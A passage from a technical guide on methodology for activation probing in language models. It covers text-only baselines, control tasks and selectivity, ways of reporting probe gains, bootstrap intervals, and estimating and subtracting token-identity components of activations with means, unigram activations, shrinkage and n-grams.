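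A stronger text-only baseline is another language model that reads the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations with language models fine-tuned or prompted for the same task, flagging conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the largest prompted models had a higher AUROC. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The comparison is useful for choosing a monitor, since probes need about a million times less compute. It is less informative about confounds, because a large model's success shows only that a good reader can infer the label from the text.

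### Control tasks and selectivity

Text baselines test whether simple properties of the text can predict the label. A probe can also memorise the words in its training data, which is a separate problem. A linear classifier with an offset in $d$ dimensions can separate $2(d+1)$ points in general position about half the time when their binary labels are random. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,194 points. If all occurrences of a word type had nearly the same activation, a linear probe on that model could therefore memorise arbitrary labels for about eight thousand types.

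Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this:

1. Draw a random label for each word type, with the labels about as common as in the real task.
2. Give every occurrence of the type that label, in both the training and the test texts.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

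A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, which assigns a random label to each word type. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them in new texts only by recognising word types it met in training. Suppose a linear probe is 95% accurate on parts of speech and 70% accurate on the control task, while a larger, nonlinear probe scores 96% and 92%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what the activations encode.

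Hewitt and Liang found this pattern on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes on its first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Hewitt and Liang concluded that accuracy alone can't show which layer represents parts of speech better.

Selectivity does not replace a text baseline. Embeddings of nouns resemble one another, so a probe on layer zero can be highly selective for parts of speech without using any context. The measure also fails when the word determines the label, as in Li and Subramani's test of lexemes, where accuracy on the control task was as high as on the real task.

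Shuffling labels across individual examples is a much weaker test than comparing the probe with a text classifier. Jeong and colleagues shuffled their training labels 1,000 times and refitted the probe each time. The real probe beat the shuffled ones in all 96 combinations of model, operation, score and way of summarising a span (p < 0.001). Their text classifier would probably pass the same test, since it also scored well above chance. The shuffles show that the labels are related to the text and that the scores are not a product of overfitting.

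### Checking the running example within matched spans

An overall gain can hide a confound that affects only some spans, so Jeong and colleagues also scored the original probe, without retraining it, on groups of spans that share some property.

The position control sorts the test spans into five bins by where they start in the solution. The AUROC for Qwen3-8B was between 0.916 and 0.973 in every bin, so the order of steps across the whole solution can't explain the score. Order within a fifth of a solution still could, to a lesser extent. The AUPRC ranged from 0.769 to 0.898, but it isn't comparable with the overall 0.742 because each bin contains only five or seven of the operations, which raises the AUPRC expected from guessing to 0.200 or 0.143.

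For vocabulary, they used the training spans to find the 5% of words most strongly associated with each operation, then tested the probe on spans containing words associated with a different operation. The probe's AUROC was 0.919 and its AUPRC 0.848 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.884 and 0.789 for Qwen2.5-7B. So in most cases, misleading words alone did not cause the probe to make mistakes. However, a 50-token span can also contain many words associated with its own operation. The test would be more convincing with the text classifier's score on the same spans, because a large drop in that score would confirm that the words are misleading.

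The lexically matched comparison uses three spans at a time. For a span $A$, they found a span $B$ with similar words but a different operation, and a span $C$ with dissimilar words but the same operation. If $s(\cdot)$ is the probe's score for $A$'s operation, the effect is

$$\Delta_A = |s(A) - s(B)| - |s(A) - s(C)|.$$

A positive value means that the probe scores $A$ closer to the span with the same operation than to the span with similar words. The median was positive for all eight operations, and the 95% interval excluded zero for all except algebra, arithmetic and recalling a formula. The median was 0.45 for arithmetic, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.88, and 4.68 for extracting information from the problem. Similarity here covers all the words in a span, so a probe that relied on a few telling words could also get a positive value.

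The probe also does worst on arithmetic in a test on 49 spans where digits and mathematical symbols make up 50–75% of the tokens. Its AUPRC was 0.510 for arithmetic, against 0.204 for guessing, and averaged 0.789 over the five operations tested. Much of what separates arithmetic from other steps may therefore be its density of digits and symbols.

Jeong and colleagues also compared occurrences of the same token in different operations. Words such as "the", "of" and "so" occur in both deductions and decompositions. Their activations were mixed together in early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers. This comparison holds the current token fixed, but its neighbours still differ. They then blocked the first token of each span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and the probe's score for the correct operation fell by 0.44 on average. A similar probe for the function of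 passages in a Harry Potter novel, such as asking or asserting something, showed no such fall. The activation therefore depends on the preceding text, which the word-counting baseline did not receive. The experiment does not show whether the model uses the earlier reasoning or just a few cue words in it.

### A small gain and a large one

Mendi and Bent found almost no gain over a text baseline when they probed Qwen3-8B's activations before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to speak. The probe predicted the model's eventual decision with an AUROC of 0.664, and a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation reached 0.631. The scores varied by 0.034 and 0.053 respectively, so the difference is within the noise. Without the text baseline, 0.664 could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had begun to decide in advance. The result was specific to short, reconstructed conversations, and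 on full conversations the probe had a modest gain over the text.

After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. The baseline of 0.631 is no longer the right comparison, because by then the model has written several hundred words about whether to speak, and the activations depend on those words too. A TF-IDF classifier that also received the reasoning would be a fairer baseline. Mendi and Bent raise the same concern about another of their probes, which may simply recover the explanation the model has just written.

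A probe on a version of the model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning scored 0.997, against 0.621 from the text alone. That gain is almost guaranteed, because the probe reads the activation from which the model is about to produce its answer.

Probes gain the most over simple baselines on texts whose wording points to the wrong class. Choo and colleagues had GPT-5 write requests of this kind. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, although the request contains the number it asks for. Another language model classified the requests without seeing the intended labels and checked them for ambiguity, which left 220. The three text baselines got all three answers right for 35.91–38.64% of these requests, while probes on four models did so for 58.18–62.27%.

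The baselines' scores fell partly by design, since the requests were meant to mislead any method that relies on surface wording. But the selection didn't depend on which requests the baselines got wrong, so it didn't guarantee the size of the gap. The probes also scored more than 30 points lower than on ordinary requests, so they too relied considerably on the wording.

The gap also varies between the three questions. On requests that target the need for outside information, the Llama 3.1 8B probe got 56 of 77 right and the best text baseline got 50. On requests that target whether something changes in the world, the probe got 71 of 73 right and the best baseline got 58.

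### Stating the gain

The raw difference is the simplest statement. For Qwen3-8B on reasoning operations it is 0.937 − 0.849, or 0.088 in AUROC. A difference of that size means more when the baseline is already close to the maximum, so researchers can also divide it by the headroom, the distance between the baseline and a perfect score:

$$\frac{s_{\text{activations}} - s_{\text{text}}}{1 - s_{\text{text}}} = \frac{0.088}{0.151} \approx 58\%.$$

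The table applies both measures to the studies above, using the strongest text baseline in each.

| Comparison | Measure | Text | Activations | Raw gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 0.849 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 58% |
| Same | AUPRC | 0.549 | 0.742 | 0.193 | 43% |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.041 | 28% |
| Same study, Gemma4-31B | AUROC | 0.802 | 0.899 | 0.097 | 49% |
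| Mendi and Bent, Qwen3-8B before reasoning | AUROC | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.033 | 9% |
| Choo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary requests | Accuracy | 0.860 | 0.940 | 0.080 | 57% |
| Same, misleading requests | Accuracy | 0.386 | 0.605 | 0.218 | 36% |

The raw gain and the share of headroom it covers can rank results differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the raw gain on misleading requests is almost three times the gain on ordinary ones, but it covers a smaller share of the headroom. The share also depends on the score used, since the same Qwen3-8B experiment closes 58% of the gap in AUROC and 43% in AUPRC. A writer who reports only one of these figures can choose the most flattering, so both raw scores should always appear beside it.

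The headroom formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, but wrong or ambiguous labels lower the maximum. If the best achievable AUROC for the reasoning operations were 0.96, the gain of 0.088 would be 79% of the headroom.

Log-loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how much probability a classifier gave to the correct label, in bits:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

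With eight equally common labels, a classifier that guesses uniformly has a loss of 3 bits. If a text classifier has a loss of 1.2 bits and a probe has a loss of 0.7 bits, the probe reduces the loss by 0.5 bits per span. This reduction is an amount of information and means the same thing whether the baseline is weak or strong. To measure what the activations add to the baseline, it is better to give one probe both the baseline's input and the activations, as in conditional probing, which a later section covers.

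The drawback of log-loss is that it penalises overconfidence. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.001 on a single example adds about 10 bits to the total loss. Researchers should therefore rescale the confidence of both classifiers on validation data before comparing them. They should also save the predicted probabilities, because log-loss can't be calculated from an AUROC, which depends only on how the examples rank.

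### Ceilings, intervals and tuning

When the baseline is nearly perfect, small errors in its score greatly change the apparent gain. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.976 for a toxicity probe on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A word-counting classifier could plausibly do well too, because toxic messages often contain words that signal toxicity. If it scored 0.955, the probe would close 47% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, but if it scored 0.965, only 31%. Log-loss can still distinguish classifiers whose AUROCs are close to 1. Two classifiers that rank every example correctly both have an AUROC of 1, but one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

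Another remedy is a harder test set, such as the misleading requests. Testing only on examples that the baseline gets wrong is not a fair substitute, because the baseline's accuracy there is zero by construction and any probe that gets even one of them right will look better.

Every reported gain also needs a confidence interval, which depends on what the researcher resamples. A bootstrap draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, recomputes the score and repeats this thousands of times. Jeong and colleagues resampled individual spans. Spans from the same solution share a topic, symbols and phrasing, so they aren't independent, and the resulting intervals are probably too narrow. Their intervals also show that the probe beats chance, but the claim at issue is that it beats a baseline that uses only the text.

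Choo and colleagues handled both problems better. Most of their test requests come in families of eight that share a scenario, and they resampled whole families. When comparing two methods, they resampled the difference between them on each request, which removes variation from some requests being harder for both methods. If $m$ examples share a family and their results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $m = 8$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this factor is 3.1, so the correct interval is about 1.8 times as wide as one that ignores the families.

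Token-level probes also need confidence intervals computed by resampling token types. In a test set of 10,000 tokens, "the" might account for 500, so a probe that predicts correctly on it can gain up to five percentage points from that word alone. Resampling whole types shows how much the gain would change with a different vocabulary. To account for variation in both texts and types, a researcher can resample each separately and weight each token by the product of its text and type counts. A token whose text was drawn twice and whose type was drawn three times counts six times.

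Finally, a gain can come from tuning the probe more carefully than the baseline. Researchers who probe 30 layers and report the best one are taking the maximum of 30 noisy scores. If the noise were independent between layers and had a standard deviation of 0.01, the maximum would be about 0.02 too high on average. Mendi and Bent avoided this bias by choosing the layer within the training data. The baseline should be tuned as carefully as the probe, by searching over regularisation strength, n-gram length and the choice between raw counts and TF-IDF. Choo and colleagues tuned the regularisation of their n-gram classifier on the same validation set they used to choose the probe's layers.

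The choice of layers and probe can change the result as much as the choice of baseline. In the bootstrap by Jeong and colleagues, which covers layers 10 to 30 of Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC over the eight operations is 0.966, compared with 0.937 in their comparison with text. The difference probably comes from which layers are averaged, and using the higher figure would raise the gain from 0.088 to 0.117. In Gemma4-31B, whether the activations beat the text depends on the probe. A simpler probe that leaves out the discriminant analysis and reads only the middle token of each span scores 0.793/0.424, below the text classifier's 0.802/0.466.

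## Predicting activations from the current token and the tokens before it

Text baselines predict a label. The same input statistics can also predict the activation itself, and researchers need that prediction before they can subtract the token's part of an activation. For the current token, the task is to find one vector $g(v)$ for each token type $v$, so that

$$x_t = g(w_t) + r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is whatever the token type alone doesn't predict. Explained variance measures how good the prediction is, with $g(w_t)$ in the place of an SAE's reconstruction.

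### Three estimates of the token part

The most direct estimate is the average activation over all occurrences of the type in a corpus:

$$\mu_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{t:\,w_t = v} x_t .$$

Regressing activations on categorical labels and keeping the residuals is equivalent to subtracting the mean activation for each label. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) did roughly this with speech models, using phonemes as the labels. One pass over the corpus gives the means for every layer, but the table is large. For Pythia-6.9B, with about 50,000 token types and 4,096 dimensions, it holds 205 million numbers per layer.

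An earlier section described this average as the best prediction from token identity alone. The reason is that, for any candidate vector $c$,

$$\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{t:\,w_t = v}\lVert x_t - c\rVert^2 = \sigma_v^2 + \lVert \mu_v - c\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the type's activations around their mean. The error is smallest when $c = \mu_v$.

To compute the unigram activation $u_v$, the researcher runs the model on two tokens, a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) followed by $v$, and keeps the activation at $v$. This requires no corpus, and 50,000 types take only 100,000 tokens to process. The result has no sampling noise, even for rare types. *Tokenized SAEs*, which built a table of unigram activations into an SAE, chose them over mean activations because they seemed less noisy and less likely to be biased, though it didn't test the two against each other.

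A ridge regression predicts the activation from the token's embedding through a linear map:

$$\hat{x}_t = \bar{x} + W^\top\big(e(w_t) - \bar{e}\big), \qquad W = (\tilde{E}^\top \tilde{E} + \lambda I)^{-1}\tilde{E}^\top \tilde{X}.$$

Each row of $\tilde{E}$ is the embedding at one position and each row of $\tilde{X}$ is the activation there, both minus their averages over the corpus, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Both matrix products depend only on the counts and the type means, since $\tilde{E}^\top\tilde{E} = \sum_v n_v (e(v)-\bar{e})(e(v)-\bar{e})^\top$ and $\tilde{E}^\top\tilde{X} = \sum_v n_v (e(v)-\bar{e})(\mu_v-\bar{x})^\top$. A researcher who has the table of means can therefore fit the regression without another pass over the corpus, and the matrix to invert is the same at every layer. The map has 16.8 million weights per layer, about a twelfth of the table's size.

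"Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", so its mean activation includes most of what the model adds when it processes the city's name. Subtracting the mean therefore removes most of the information about the city along with the token's own contribution. The unigram activation contains only what the model associates with "Angeles" alone, so subtracting it leaves more of the information about the city. The two activations differ less for a word such as "the", which occurs in every kind of context, because the contexts largely average out in the mean.

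The typical context in the mean makes it a more aggressive control, but can be an advantage for other purposes, such as building word vectors. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes a 2020 comparison by Bommasani and colleagues, who gave contextual models words both alone and inside sentences. On standard tests of whether similar words have similar vectors, vectors from words alone did very badly, and averages over many sentences did best.

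The regression uses data from common tokens to make predictions for rare ones with similar embeddings. If "Tulsa" occurs only twice in the corpus, its prediction draws on "Boston" and "Chicago", which occur far more often. But a linear map with 4,096 inputs can't fit 50,000 token types independently. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) followed the mean activation of each token type through the layers of a model with 768 dimensions and concluded that the flow is nonlinear, which suggests that a linear map from the embedding misses some of the token part.

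| Estimate | Typical context | Computation | Rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Included | One pass over a corpus | Noisy |
| Unigram activation | Excluded | Two tokens per type | Exact |
| Ridge regression on the embedding | Included only where it varies linearly with the embedding | One matrix inversion, after the means | Borrows from similar types |

### The prefix for unigram activations

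Running the model on $v$ with nothing before it is the simplest way to get a unigram activation, but it works badly because, in many models, activations at the first position are outliers that hardly depend on the token there (see the section on position).

One experiment measured the cosine similarity between activations in their full context and activations from short texts, using 50 sequences of 1,024 tokens and several models, including GPT-2 and Gemma. The short texts were $v$ alone, BOS followed by $v$, and $v$ after some other token, including a randomly chosen one. A control put BOS before a fixed random token and left out $v$. In every model, all the two-token texts gave a higher similarity than $v$ alone, and in the Gemma models the texts that began with BOS gave the highest. Another experiment used six such strategies to fill the lookup tables of SAEs on GPT-2 before training,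 and every two-token strategy led to a lower reconstruction error than $v$ alone.

The control beat $v$ alone even though it didn't contain $v$. Much of the cosine similarity must therefore come from something that all activations share, which also raises the scores of the better strategies. Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular parts, one common to all tokens, one for the token type and one for the context, with squared lengths of 4, 0.5 and 1. A perfect estimate of the first two parts has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the activation, and the estimate for a wrong token still has 0.80. Subtracting the common part from the activation and both estimates lowers these figures to 0.58 and 0.

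Researchers should therefore subtract the average activation and the average unigram activation before comparing the two. The prediction is then

$$\hat{x}_t = \bar{x} + \alpha\,(u_{w_t} - \bar{u}),$$

with a single number $\alpha$ per layer to fit by least squares. Centring also removes the effect of position that all unigram activations have in common, because every one of them comes from the second position of a text.

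### Rare tokens and shrinkage

If a token type occurs only once in the corpus, its mean equals its single activation, so its residual is zero. In general, the residuals of a type with $n_v$ occurrences keep a fraction $1 - 1/n_v$ of the variance around the true mean, which is half for a type that occurs twice.

The same effect inflates explained variance. If the activations were pure noise, unrelated to the token, a lookup table with $V$ token types, fitted to $N$ tokens, would still explain about $(V-1)/(N-1)$ of their variance on the text used to fit it. This is because, after subtracting the overall mean, the table has $V-1$ free values per dimension and the data have $N-1$. With 50,000 types and 1 million tokens, that is 5%.

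Word frequencies are very uneven, so many types occur far fewer times than the average of 20. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the type at rank $r$ occurs about $87{,}700/r$ times in such a corpus. The median type, at rank 25,000, occurs three or four times.

Suppose each token type's activations have a variance of 1 around their true mean, and these true means have a variance of 0.5 around the overall mean, with both variances summed over dimensions. Predicting the overall mean for every token gives an expected squared error of 1.5 on new text. Estimating a type's mean from a single occurrence gives an error of 2, so subtracting that estimate is worse than subtracting the overall mean. An estimate from two occurrences gives an error of 1.5, the same as the overall mean.

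Shrinkage fixes this. Like $\alpha$ in the label lookup table, it pulls the estimates for rare types towards the overall value:

$$\tilde{\mu}_v = \bar{x} + \frac{n_v}{n_v + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\,(\mu_v - \bar{x}),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within types and $\tau^2$ the variance between them. In the example $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 2, so a type with four occurrences gets a weight of $4/(4+2)$, or 0.67.

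| Occurrences | Residual variance on the text used for fitting | Error on new text, plain mean | Shrinkage weight | Error on new text, shrunken mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

A researcher can estimate both variances from the corpus. The sum of squared residuals divided by $N - V$ gives $\sigma^2$. The average of $\lVert\mu_v - \bar{x}\rVert^2 - \sigma^2/n_v$ over types gives $\tau^2$. Subtracting $\sigma^2/n_v$ removes the spread due to sampling noise. A ridge regression on one-hot token identity with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ produces the same shrunken means.

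It is better to shrink towards the embedding regression's prediction for the type than towards the overall mean. If that regression accounts for 60% of the variance between types, the remaining variance $\tau^2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ rises to 5. For a type with a single occurrence, the error on new text then falls from 1.33 to 1.17.

Many studies drop rare words. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) set a minimum number of contexts per word, and also a maximum so that very common words wouldn't have too much influence. A minimum of 5 occurrences still leaves the variance of the residuals 20% too low, while a minimum of 50 reduces the shortfall to 2%. Dropping rare words limits any conclusion to common ones, which is a problem for SAEs because latents for names and technical terms fire mostly on rare tokens.

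### Fitting on separate text

Shrinkage improves the estimate, but a token's own activation still contributes to the vector that a researcher subtracts from it. This leakage makes residuals shorter for rare tokens than for common ones, so a probe trained on the residuals can use their length to tell the two apart.

The solution is to estimate the token part on different text. This is usually easy, because the table of means needs no labels and ordinary text is plentiful. The text should still resemble the texts under study. If the means come from web pages and the analysis uses mathematical proofs, the residual for "let" will contain the difference between its everyday and mathematical uses.

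When suitable text is scarce, cross-fitting uses all of it:

1. Divide the documents into five groups.
2. For each group, estimate the means and the shrinkage weights on the other four.
3. Subtract those means from the activations in the group that was left out.

The data has to be divided into groups by document. A rare surname may occur thirty times in one article and nowhere else. If those occurrences are spread across the groups at random, the table will include the effect of the article's topic as part of the effect of the surname.

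There is a shortcut that leaves out only the token itself. Excluding $x_t$ from its type's mean gives the residual

$$x_t - \mu_{v,-t} = \frac{n_v}{n_v - 1}\,(x_t - \mu_v),$$

which requires no refitting. It has two drawbacks. Other occurrences in the same document still contribute, and without shrinkage the residuals of rare tokens become too long instead of too short, with twice the proper variance at two occurrences. Frequency remains readable from the length. Researchers should therefore report results separately for rare and common types, whichever estimate they use.

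A different test splits the vocabulary, so that the test words do not appear in training. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) did this when predicting how similar a model's activations are for pairs of words. It put 80% of the words in a training set and 20% in a test set, and formed pairs only within each set. It centred the activations using the average of the training words only, and avoided a common reweighting of word counts because the totals used in it would have included the test words. Of the estimates based on a corpus, only the embedding regression can pass such a test. Its score on unseen types shows whether it has found a general relation between embeddings and activations or only fitted the training words.

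*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) trained ridge regressions to predict word vectors from ratings of how concrete each word is, then subtracted the predictions from the vectors of 40 held-out words. It did the same for word frequency, word length and spelling similarity. The method assumes that each property affects the vectors linearly, so a nonlinear effect would remain after the subtraction. According to the speech study, such regressions can also leave some of the target information in place or remove more than they should.

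### Bigrams and longer n-grams

Every method of estimating the token part extends to the last two tokens, the last three and so on. Means are harder to estimate for n-grams, mainly because most n-grams occur rarely. A vocabulary of 50,000 types allows 2.5 billion bigrams, but a corpus of 1 million tokens contains at most 1 million of them. If it contains 400,000 different bigrams, a table of their means would explain 40% of the variance in pure noise on the text used to fit it.

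Back-off deals with sparse counts by falling back on the shorter n-gram. With shrinkage, this becomes gradual:

$$\tilde{\mu}_{uv} = \tilde{\mu}_v + \frac{n_{uv}}{n_{uv} + k}\,(\mu_{uv} - \tilde{\mu}_v),$$

where $u$ is the previous token and $k$ is the variance within bigrams divided by the variance between bigrams that end in the same token. Suppose the variance of 1 within a type consists of 0.25 between its bigrams and 0.75 within them, so that $k = 3$. If "not good" occurs nine times, its own mean gets a weight of 0.75. If "scarcely good" occurs once, its mean gets 0.25 and the rest comes from "good". A bigram that never occurs gets the mean for "good" unchanged. Trigrams shrink towards bigrams in the same way.

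A regression on the last $k$ embeddings avoids counting altogether:

$$\hat{x}_t = b + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} W_j^\top e(w_{t-j}).$$

For Pythia-6.9B and four tokens, the regression has 16,384 inputs and 67 million weights per layer, a third of the size of the unigram table. It only adds the tokens' contributions together, so "not" contributes the same vector before "good" as before "bad", and anything the model computes from the combination stays in the residual. The regression is therefore a conservative control, and a good choice when the feature under study depends on how words combine.

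Neuroscientists have used a baseline of this kind to explain brain activity. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* joined static vectors for the ten preceding words into one vector, then reduced it and GPT-2's activations to 50 dimensions each. It compared how well the two predicted neural responses to a story. GPT-2's activations captured information in the responses that the static vectors did not.

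Neighbouring words are correlated, which complicates regressions on several tokens. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* points out that a word's vector partly predicts the vector of the word before it. A regression on only the current token therefore captures some of what the previous token contributes, and the improvement from adding the previous token understates its influence. The study removed the overlap by regressing each word's vector on the one before. In "You know my methods", this removed the part of "know" that "You" predicts and the part of "my" that "know" predicts. Researchers who want to divide the variance between tokens have to choose the order in which they remove the overlap, and report it.

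The remaining option is to run the model on BOS and only the last $n$ tokens. This captures interactions between the tokens and needs no counts. For 1 million positions and $n = 3$, the model processes 4 million tokens, or fewer if the researcher stores the results for n-grams that recur. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that in GPT-2 small, three tokens often approximate the full-context activation well. However, it measures this by cosine similarity, which is inflated by the part that the activations share.

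Longer n-grams also include more of the model's own computation. Feucht and colleagues, whose probes the next part describes, note that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means anything like the whole word, so the model has to learn to recognise it. Running the model on only the last four tokens includes that recognition, so subtracting the result removes a learned feature along with the spelling. Subtracting a two-token run already removes the negation in "not good", and subtracting a run on the whole text leaves nothing.

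No value of $n$ separates input statistics from learning, so it is most informative to report results for several values. If a probe keeps its accuracy after unigrams are removed but loses it after bigrams are removed, the probe depended on pairs of adjacent words. This doesn't show whether the model stored the pairs as fixed phrases or worked out what they mean together.

### How much the token explains at each depth

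The current token can explain little of the variance in a layer's activations and still be decodable from them. In the first section's example, where a vector ten times as long as the token's embedding is added to it, the token accounts for about 1% of the squared length, yet a linear readout usually identifies it. Explained variance measures how much a subtraction will change the activations, but a decodability test is needed to tell whether a probe could still use the token.

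An early estimate of the first kind is still the best known. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked how well a single fixed vector could replace a word's activations in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. For each word with at least five contexts, the measure was

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the word's activations. This is the share that one direction can account for. Because activations in these models all point in a similar direction, Ethayarajh subtracted the same figure for randomly chosen words. The average result was below 5% at every layer of all three models. Before the subtraction it was about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

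Token identity may explain more than 5% of the variance despite Ethayarajh's result of less than 5%. In the example with a common part of 4, a token part of 0.5 and a context part of 1, token identity explains 0.5 of the 1.5 that varies, or 33%. By Ethayarajh's definition, a word scores about 4.5/5.5 and random words about 4/5.5, a difference of 9 percentage points. If the common part is 40, the difference falls to about 1 point, although token identity still explains 33%.

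The 30% figure is also hard to reconcile with the definition. Ethayarajh reports an average cosine of roughly 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2. For vectors of equal length with that average cosine, one direction accounts for at least 60%. Perhaps the computation first subtracted each word's mean, as standard principal component analysis does. If so, it removed the fixed vector whose usefulness it was meant to measure.

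Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated how much information an activation carries about its token. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the activations into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between cluster and token. The mutual information fell from layer to layer in a model trained to predict the next word. It fell much less in a model trained for translation, and in a model trained to fill in hidden words it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Clustering discards detail, so these figures are lower bounds on the information in the activations. If token identity accounts for only a small part of the variance, it will hardly affect which cluster an activation falls into, even if a probe could still find it.

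In newer models, a few extreme dimensions can dominate the variance. Li and Subramani found activations as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of their GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, one or two principal components explain most of the variance. If such a component holds 90% of the variance and is unrelated to the token, a predictor that explains half of the remaining variance scores only 5%. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the first positions and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before computing the score.

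The most careful calculation is in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), which grouped activations near the output of several models by the next token. It kept only tokens with at least 50 occurrences, which limits the fitted noise to about 2%. It divided the variance into parts within each token type, between types of the same category, and between categories. Token identity within categories accounted for 4–13% and the categories themselves for 4.3–12%, except in GPT-2 XL, where the categories reached 28%. Outside GPT-2 XL, at least three quarters of the variance therefore lies between activations that precede the same token. The same division works for the current token. The study also gives a reason to prefer shares of variance to distances, since an earlier version used a measure that depends on the number of dimensions and found a false trend of two orders of magnitude with model size.

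How well token identity can be decoded at different depths is better documented. The accuracies below come from Li and Subramani's linear probes for a word's lexeme, which is close to token identity but not the same.

| Model | Input | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
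| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

Accuracy at the input is below 1, probably because the probe receives only the last piece of a word that the tokenizer splits, and because many lexemes are rare. Accuracy at later layers should be compared with this initial value. In the older models, the probe's accuracy in identifying the word falls steadily with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, it is lowest in the middle layers and then recovers, as in the models in which Rizwan and colleagues probed for the token itself. The larger models retain most of their initial accuracy even at the output, so a control for token identity is necessary at every depth.

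Probe accuracy differs greatly between kinds of token, which an average over all tokens doesn't show. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on activations from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the three tokens before it and the next one. On ordinary text, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", it dropped sharply within the early layers. First and middle tokens of names didn't show this drop. Feucht and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

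They also checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training, and found that word sequences from names and from other text were about equally common in the training data. However, the probes had little training data overall. Each one for Llama-2-7b has 131 million weights but was trained on 428,000 tokens, an average of 13 per token type. Each also took 6 to 8 hours to train on one GPU, so the 170 probes for one model took at least 1,000 GPU-hours, while a table of type means needs a single pass over a corpus.

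Erasure also affects the estimates. The mean activation for the token "astern" averages over "northeastern", "southeastern" and other words whose activations have little in common by the middle layers, so it predicts each of them poorly. Researchers can reduce this problem by computing separate means for a token when it stands alone and when it ends a longer word.

Models also remove token information through individual neurons that researchers can identify. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the MLP neurons of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five token types accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of those types. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers, most of which detect variants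 of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The detectors in each layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers cover different tokens, and together they cover more than 10,000. Bigrams and trigrams showed the same pattern.

Over 80% of these detectors write a vector that points away from the token that triggered them. The "weather" neuron, for example, makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" less likely. Subtracting the original embedding, already an unreliable control in later layers, can therefore make the token easier to read from the activation. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and detectors have written −0.9 along its direction, which leaves 0.1. Subtracting the embedding then gives −0.9, a larger value with the opposite sign. The type mean and the unigram activation don't have this problem because they include what the detectors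 write.

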